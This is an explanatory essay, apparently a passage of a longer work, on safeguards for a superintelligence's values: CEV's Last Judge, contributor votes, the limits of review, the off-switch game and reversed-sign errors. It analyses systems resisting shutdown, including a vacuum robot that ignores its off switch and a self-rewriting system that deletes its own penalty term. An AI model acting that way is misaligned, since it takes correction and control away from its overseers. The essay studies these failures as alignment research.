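Arbital explains the case for and against looking at the result before launch by imagining that the ancient Greeks had invented superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. If they build CEV instead and look at the result before launching it, they may be horrified to find no glorious deaths and override it. If they refuse on principle to look, a bug may turn their world into paperclips. Looking helps the builders debug, but it also creates a *moral hazard* because it tempts them to replace the result with what they wanted all along.

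Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. He thought that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. He likewise expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today. If he is right, a reviewer's horror is only weak evidence of a fault in the specification.

One of Yudkowsky's examples shows how hard the judge's task could be. In the predicted future, infants develop according to their own extrapolated wishes and grow into strange minds that are no longer human. The judge sees weeping parents and reads sophisticated philosophical arguments for letting the infants go. Yudkowsky did not expect this outcome, but he admitted that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

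In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a similar review, which he calls *ratification*. An *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, could predict what a more independent AI would do if its builders launched it. The prediction might prevent a catastrophe, but the project's sponsors might also learn things about the future from it that make them less willing to defer to a process like CEV.

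If the launch could kill everyone, that risk is far more serious than a sponsor demanding a larger share. Sponsors might also be less tempted to do this if the oracle removed names and shuffled identifying details in the review. A sponsor could then see that one group does badly without knowing whether it is his own.

In Arbital's version, if the judge refuses, only the judge's one-bit answer may reach the programmers. It suggests that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. This would stop any other information from getting out, but it would also give the judge a strong reason to answer 1.

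### A vote by the people who built it

Arbital also proposes a check for a particular fear, that most people are selfish even after extrapolation. Suppose 90% of humanity would accept a world where they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. The project's contributors would not want to have built such a world, but they have no obvious right to impose their own. The proposed compromise has four steps:

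1. Extrapolate everyone's volition.
2. Extrapolate the contributors' volition separately, and let it vote yes or no on the result.
3. After a no, extrapolate everyone again, leaving out those parts of people's thinking that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolation votes on this too.
4. After a second no, shut down.

The contributors' extrapolation must vote without considering what would follow a rejection. Otherwise, it might reject an acceptable first result to get a second one it might prefer.

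The scheme limits the contributors' influence to two votes, and nobody has to look at the future. The vote is a check on selfish majorities, but a poor check on errors in the extrapolation, because the voters are extrapolations too. If the code misreads brains in a way that makes cruelty look harmless, it could produce both a cruel future and voters who approve of it.

### What the judge could actually see

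A judge reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would read about 44 million words in a year. For a future with eight billion people, that is one word for every 180 people, so the judge has to rely on a summary or a sample.

A summary can mislead reviewers even if nobody intends to deceive them. Suppose the value object leaves out privacy. If the system that writes the summary uses the same value object to decide what is important, it can describe a million features of the future without mentioning that privacy has disappeared. The system can point out a mistake only if it has information that people would consider it a mistake.

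A random sample avoids this. The judge could roll dice to pick 300 people and spend about a day on each of their lives. If nothing is badly wrong in any of them, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of lives have a serious fault that the judge would recognise. But 1% of eight billion people is 80 million. The sample also shows only what the system predicts, so a mistake in the prediction will mislead the judge.

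Arbital warns that a simulated future could contain things that directly manipulate the mind of anyone who sees them. The one-bit limit restricts only what comes out of the judge's room, so a judge whom the simulation has manipulated can still answer 1.

### What a pass is worth

Even a very good reviewer gives less assurance than one might expect. Suppose that one candidate in ten is sound, and that the review passes every sound candidate and catches nine in ten of the others. Of 100 candidates, 10 are sound and all of them pass. Of the 90 unsound ones, the review catches 81 and lets 9 through. So 19 candidates pass, and the chance that any one of them is sound is

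$$\frac{10}{10 + 9} \approx 53\%$$

The review has raised this chance from 10% to 53%, which is a large improvement but hardly enough to stake the future on. The result depends heavily on how good the candidates were to begin with, and on whether the judge mistakes progress for error:

| Sound candidates in 100 | Sound ones that pass | Unsound ones that pass | Chance that a pass is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
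| 1 | 1 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| 10, but the judge rejects half of them as horrifying | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 91% |

A second reviewer who also catches nine in ten faults would raise the figure from 53% to 92% if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. If the second reviewer misses exactly the same faults as the first, the figure stays at 53%. Two people from the same team, looking at the same summary, are probably closer to the second case.

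The calculation also assumes that the team discards the candidates that fail. A team that has worked for years on a value specification would more likely repair them. If it fixes whatever the reviewer complained about in each of the 81 rejected candidates, and resubmits them until they pass, all 100 candidates will pass.

If each rejected candidate had only the fault that the reviewer saw, and the team fixed it, then 91 of the 100 candidates that eventually pass are sound. But the visible fault may have been one effect of a deeper mistake that also has effects nobody can see. If the team removed only the visible effect every time, 10 are sound, and the reviewer still sees 100 passes.

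In general, let $H$ mean that a candidate has a hidden fault. By Bayes' rule, the odds of $H$ after a pass are

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } H \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid H)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

If the team patches every candidate until it passes, both probabilities of passing are 1. The first fraction on the right is therefore 1, and the pass does not change the odds of a hidden fault.

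Arbital makes this point about a project that keeps redefining CEV because the extrapolation doesn't give coherent answers. After a dozen tries, it says, the version that passes would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws are all hidden, rather than one without flaws. This is a reason besides fairness for Yudkowsky's limit of three tries, which forces the team to find out why an attempt failed.

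The team can keep some of the review's value by reserving a reviewer who takes no part in the repairs and looks only once, at the end. That reviewer can catch faults that the others overlooked or that the repairs introduced, but not faults that no reviewer could see.

### Cederborg's objection

In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Thomas Cederborg argues that adding such a judge does not make it less urgent to work out which values a system should aim at. He is responding to people who think this question can wait because an off switch would stop a bad launch.

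He starts with three ordinary ways the safeguard could fail. The switch may not work. Reckless people who are sure of their values may remove it. Or careful people may disable it because it keeps stopping the launch and they wrongly conclude that it is broken. They might do this if they feared that a rival was about to launch something terrible.

His main argument is about a switch that works. In the version he discusses, the switch belongs to an extrapolated, wiser version of a volunteer he calls Steve. This seems better than giving it to the real Steve, who might not understand the future he has to judge. But the extrapolation rests on assumptions about what a human mind is, and one of them may be wrong.

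Cederborg imagines that the procedure therefore produces something based on Steve's neurons that isn't quite human. This being understands everything, including that the planned values will hurt Steve. But it also knows that it isn't human and feels it has no business vetoing a human decision, so it approves. The real Steve doesn't object either, because he doesn't see what is wrong with the plan. The AI treats the planned values as its goal, so it has no reason to consider them a mistake.

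Designers can make this worse by accepting only an extrapolated judge who approves of the extrapolation procedure. Suppose that four of ten possible extrapolated versions of Steve disapprove of the procedure because they understand that it has a flaw. The rule excludes those four. If the same flaw affects the values that the AI will act on, the designers have excluded every version of Steve who could have warned them.

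Cederborg doesn't oppose having a judge. He compares it to a seatbelt, which helps a sensible driver but endangers one who thinks it makes crashes harmless. He also mentions brakes, which can help a driver arrive safely somewhere far worse than a crash. Similarly, a judge who stops every launch with a bug might help a team eventually succeed in launching exactly the wrong values.

One could reply that Yudkowsky's judge was an ordinary person, whose mind doesn't depend on the extrapolation and so can't inherit its faults. Cederborg would answer that an ordinary person doesn't understand what is wrong with the plan. But a person who misses the flaw in a formula may still recognise that its result is bad, and one flaw that Cederborg found is a good example.

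One way to combine people's extrapolated wishes is to let them bargain. In Bostrom's original proposal for such bargaining, if the parties fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose 1% of people genuinely want everyone else to suffer. For everyone else, a good future is worth at most 1, an empty one is worth 0, and the future that this 1% wants is worth −100. The lottery is then worth at most

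$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

This is worse than an empty future, so the other 99% would accept almost any demand to avoid the lottery, and the 1% could take everything.

In a 2023 note on Arbital's page, Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out the lottery as a starting point for bargaining. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

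A Last Judge who saw the resulting future would probably answer 0 without doing any arithmetic, so the review would have been useful. But under Arbital's rules, the programmers would learn only that the answer was 0, and they would have used one of their three tries without knowing what to change. Cederborg's analysis took only some thought and identified the faulty rule. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* adds that such analysis can reduce the risk even if nobody finds a good set of values, because knowing which ones to avoid is useful.

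### Can a flawed start correct itself?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) relies more on the hope that a rough first version will replace itself with code that humanity would rather run than on a final review. Yudkowsky writes that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now," so the first version would also look for things that people will regret.

To protect this process, he left out anything that later versions could not undo. For example, he rejected a design that carries out each person's wishes separately. Humanity acting together could decide to switch to that design, but separate individuals could not switch back. He also expected humanity to add a list of inalienable rights, but he did not include one himself because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

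Later correction is difficult because the flawed version chooses its own replacement. Suppose a bug makes the code miscount the wishes of 20% of humanity, perhaps because their brain readings are less clear. The first version polls everyone on whether its successor should count people equally. All of the miscounted 20% say yes. The other 80% are split, with 35% of humanity in favour and 45% against. A correct count would be 55 to 45 in favour.

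Let $w$ be the weight that the buggy code gives to the miscounted group, where 1 is correct and 0 means that it ignores them. The successor counts everyone equally if

$$35 + 20w > 45 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > 0.5$$

With a weight of 0.6, the yes votes win 47 to 45, and the successor has no trace of the bug. With a weight of 0.4, they lose 43 to 45, and the successor may exclude the group altogether. The bug would then have led to a deliberate exclusion, and nothing in the new code would look like a mistake.

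Yudkowsky recognised that a version of this danger could arise without any bug. If 80% of humanity agreed with one another and 20% disagreed, the 80% might vote to exclude the rest, which he called "a real possibility". His remedy was the off switch rather than a written-in protection for the minority, because such a protection would mean that the programmers decide the outcome. Even a correct first version might settle at any of several stable endpoints.

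The first version can also call a programmer, or shut down, if people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate. But a bug that ignores 20% of humanity might make the results look more orderly by removing some of the disagreement.

People outside the process might notice the error, but Yudkowsky guessed that seeing CEV's internal reasoning would harm humanity. He worried that people would stop developing their own philosophies and ask their extrapolated selves instead. If he is right, giving people the information they need to spot a mistake would also discourage them from thinking for themselves.

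*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) presents a more recent hope for self-correction that doesn't involve CEV. It argues that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would be much better than fixing current values permanently. He says the handover should happen only once the AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested, so the proposal still needs a way to establish that they are. Testers would have to check how an AI responds to arguments as well as what it values now, because an AI with excellent values could still lose them to a clever bad argument.

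### The off-switch game

People could also keep an off switch after the launch. But a system that maximises a fixed score usually scores less when it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. Yudkowsky noted that, for the same reason, it won't let anyone change the scoring formula.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) showed that uncertainty can remove a robot's reason to resist being switched off. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person, and only the person knows $U$. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

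Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, the person allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. In general,

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

Here $E$ is the average over the robot's beliefs. The left side is the value of waiting for a person who always decides correctly, and it is never lower than the value of either of the other two options.

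Real people make mistakes. In this example, let $p$ be the robot's probability that the action is good, and $q$ the chance that the person decides wrongly. Waiting is then worth $10(p - q)$ and acting is worth $10(2p - 1)$, so waiting is better than acting if

$$q < 1 - p$$

The robot should wait if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. At 60% confidence, it should wait for anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but at 99% confidence, it should wait only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time. As the robot becomes more confident, it has less reason to obey, even if its confidence is mistaken.

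In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot helps a person while learning what that person wants. Its programmers have to specify which values it considers possible for that person. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives scenarios where an error in this specification removes the robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command.

For example, suppose the programmers of a robot vacuum cleaner assume that cleaning now is worth between 1 and 9 points to its owner, with an average of 5. They forget that a baby may be asleep. The baby wakes up, and the owner presses the off switch. Every value in the robot's range favors cleaning, so the robot treats the press as a mistake. If owners decide wrongly 5% of the time, waiting for permission is worth 4.75 points and cleaning at once is worth 5, so by its own estimate the robot does better if it ignores the switch.

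Pressing the switch again doesn't help, because the programmers gave "cleaning now is harmful" a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies that prior by how well the possibility explains the evidence, so the result is still zero.

The extreme case is a system that treats its finished value specification as certainly correct, because it has no uncertainty for a person to resolve. So the off switch is least reliable when the specification is wrong and the system doesn't allow for that, which is the situation the switch is meant for.

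Carey argues that a shutdown command should work under weaker assumptions, so that the system might obey as long as one small, verified module is correct, even if the programmers made mistakes in the rest. He also discusses why simple ways of arranging this run into difficulties. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, likewise treat error-tolerant designs as a research problem separate from specifying values. People could at least read a small shutdown module and perhaps prove it correct, but it would protect only against faults that someone notices in time to shut the system down.

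### Making a reversed sign less harmful

Designers can also try to limit the damage from an uncorrected error. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* considers errors that could lead to outcomes worse than everyone's death. If a system contains a complete and accurate account $V$ of what people value, a single reversed sign makes it pursue $-V$, the worst future people can imagine. OpenAI's 2019 bug was a harmless example of such a reversal. A system with a crude goal, such as making paperclips, carries less of this risk because the reverse of its goal has nothing to do with human suffering.

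One apparent remedy is to add a decoy. Let $U = V + W$, where $W$ gives an enormous penalty to something that nobody would otherwise care about, such as a slip of paper with a certain meaningless code on it. Invented numbers show what each version would choose:

| Future | $V$ | $W$ | $U = V + W$ | Everything reversed: $-U$ | Only $V$ reversed: $-V + W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 0 | **100** | −100 | −100 |
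| Full of coded slips, no people | 0 | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | **1,000,000** | −1,000,000 |
| Worse than death | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 | **1,000** |

If an error reverses all of $U$, the system fills the universe with slips of paper. Everyone dies, but nobody suffers forever. The decoy doesn't help if the error reverses $V$ before the program adds $W$, which could happen if $V$ is a reward model and the bug is in its training.

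Arbital gives a different reason why the decoy fails. A system that can rewrite itself would notice that the slips are a danger only because its own values mention them. For example, an enemy would have no reason to threaten to print them if the system didn't care. The system could therefore best prevent the slips by deleting $W$ from its successor, which would remove the protection.

A possible repair is to penalize an event that people don't care about but that would sometimes happen anyway. Deleting the penalty wouldn't stop the event, so the system would have no reason to delete it. The designers would need to set the penalty so that the system spends only a little effort preventing the event and doesn't neglect everything else.

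Arbital prefers a more thorough solution: never giving an early system a complete account of human values. Such a system would do limited tasks and avoid all side effects its operators had not approved. People labeling examples for it would give death and anything worse the same label, "bad". A reversed sign could still kill everyone, but the system would lack the information needed to find something worse.

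One reader of the page objected that the system would be indifferent if it had to choose between a future where everyone dies and one that is worse, and that it would refuse to help a severely ill person who begged to die. A second reader doubted that a system could learn what people value without learning what they hate, since we work out how much someone values freedom from pain by comparing it with pain.

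The second objection is especially strong for a complete value specification, which has to rank the outcomes people fear most. Its designers can't leave those outcomes out to guard against a reversed sign, so they would have to prevent the error by other means, such as tests with known answers and ordinary code checks, which detect it easily. A system that learned reversed values during training would probably also misbehave visibly while it was still weak. Installing a finished value object with its sign reversed in an already very capable system would give no such warning.

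### How much error is too much?

Researchers disagree about how closely a value specification has to match the intended values. Bostrom is fairly optimistic in *Superintelligence*. He argues that an imperfect system with sound foundations would gradually repair itself. He also points out that the reachable universe has so many resources that humanity could accept wasting some of them.

Whether waste matters depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose $10^{50}$ units are available and an error wastes 99% of them, leaving $10^{48}$. If value is proportional to resources, the error destroys 99% of the value. If value grows with the logarithm of resources, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount, the future keeps 48/50 of its value, or 96%. People who care mainly about living well themselves may be closer to the logarithmic view, while those who want as many good lives as possible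 are closer to the proportional one.

The same is true of omissions. Suppose ten things matter, a system has 100 units of resources to divide among them, and each thing is worth the square root of what it receives. If the total value is the sum of these, an equal division is best, with a total of $10\sqrt{10} \approx 31.6$. If the specification omits one of the ten, the system divides everything equally among the other nine, for a total of $9\sqrt{100/9} = 30$, a loss of about 5%.

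But suppose the ten values multiply, because a life without freedom or other people, for example, is worth nothing however pleasant the rest of it is. The forgotten value gets nothing, so the product is zero and the loss is 100%. Yudkowsky's warnings about incomplete lists of principles fit this second picture better. Choosing between the two pictures is itself a question about values, so the designers can't work out how much error they can tolerate without settling part of what the specification is supposed to settle.

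Bostrom has suggested that people who care about the long-term future should concentrate on preventing existential catastrophes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) shows that this would make sense if likely futures were "dichotomous in value", but it argues that many actions can improve the long-term future in other ways. If so, a somewhat better value specification could lead to a somewhat better future, and small errors would be worth removing even after the danger of extinction had passed.

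Self-correction could turn small differences in the initial errors into very different futures. In the voting example, a weight of 0.51 leads to a successor that counts everyone, while a weight of 0.49 leads to one that may permanently exclude a fifth of humanity. If a team knew where this threshold was, it could aim for a weight well above it and tolerate quite large errors. Otherwise, it would have to treat every error in how the first version counts people as potentially permanent.
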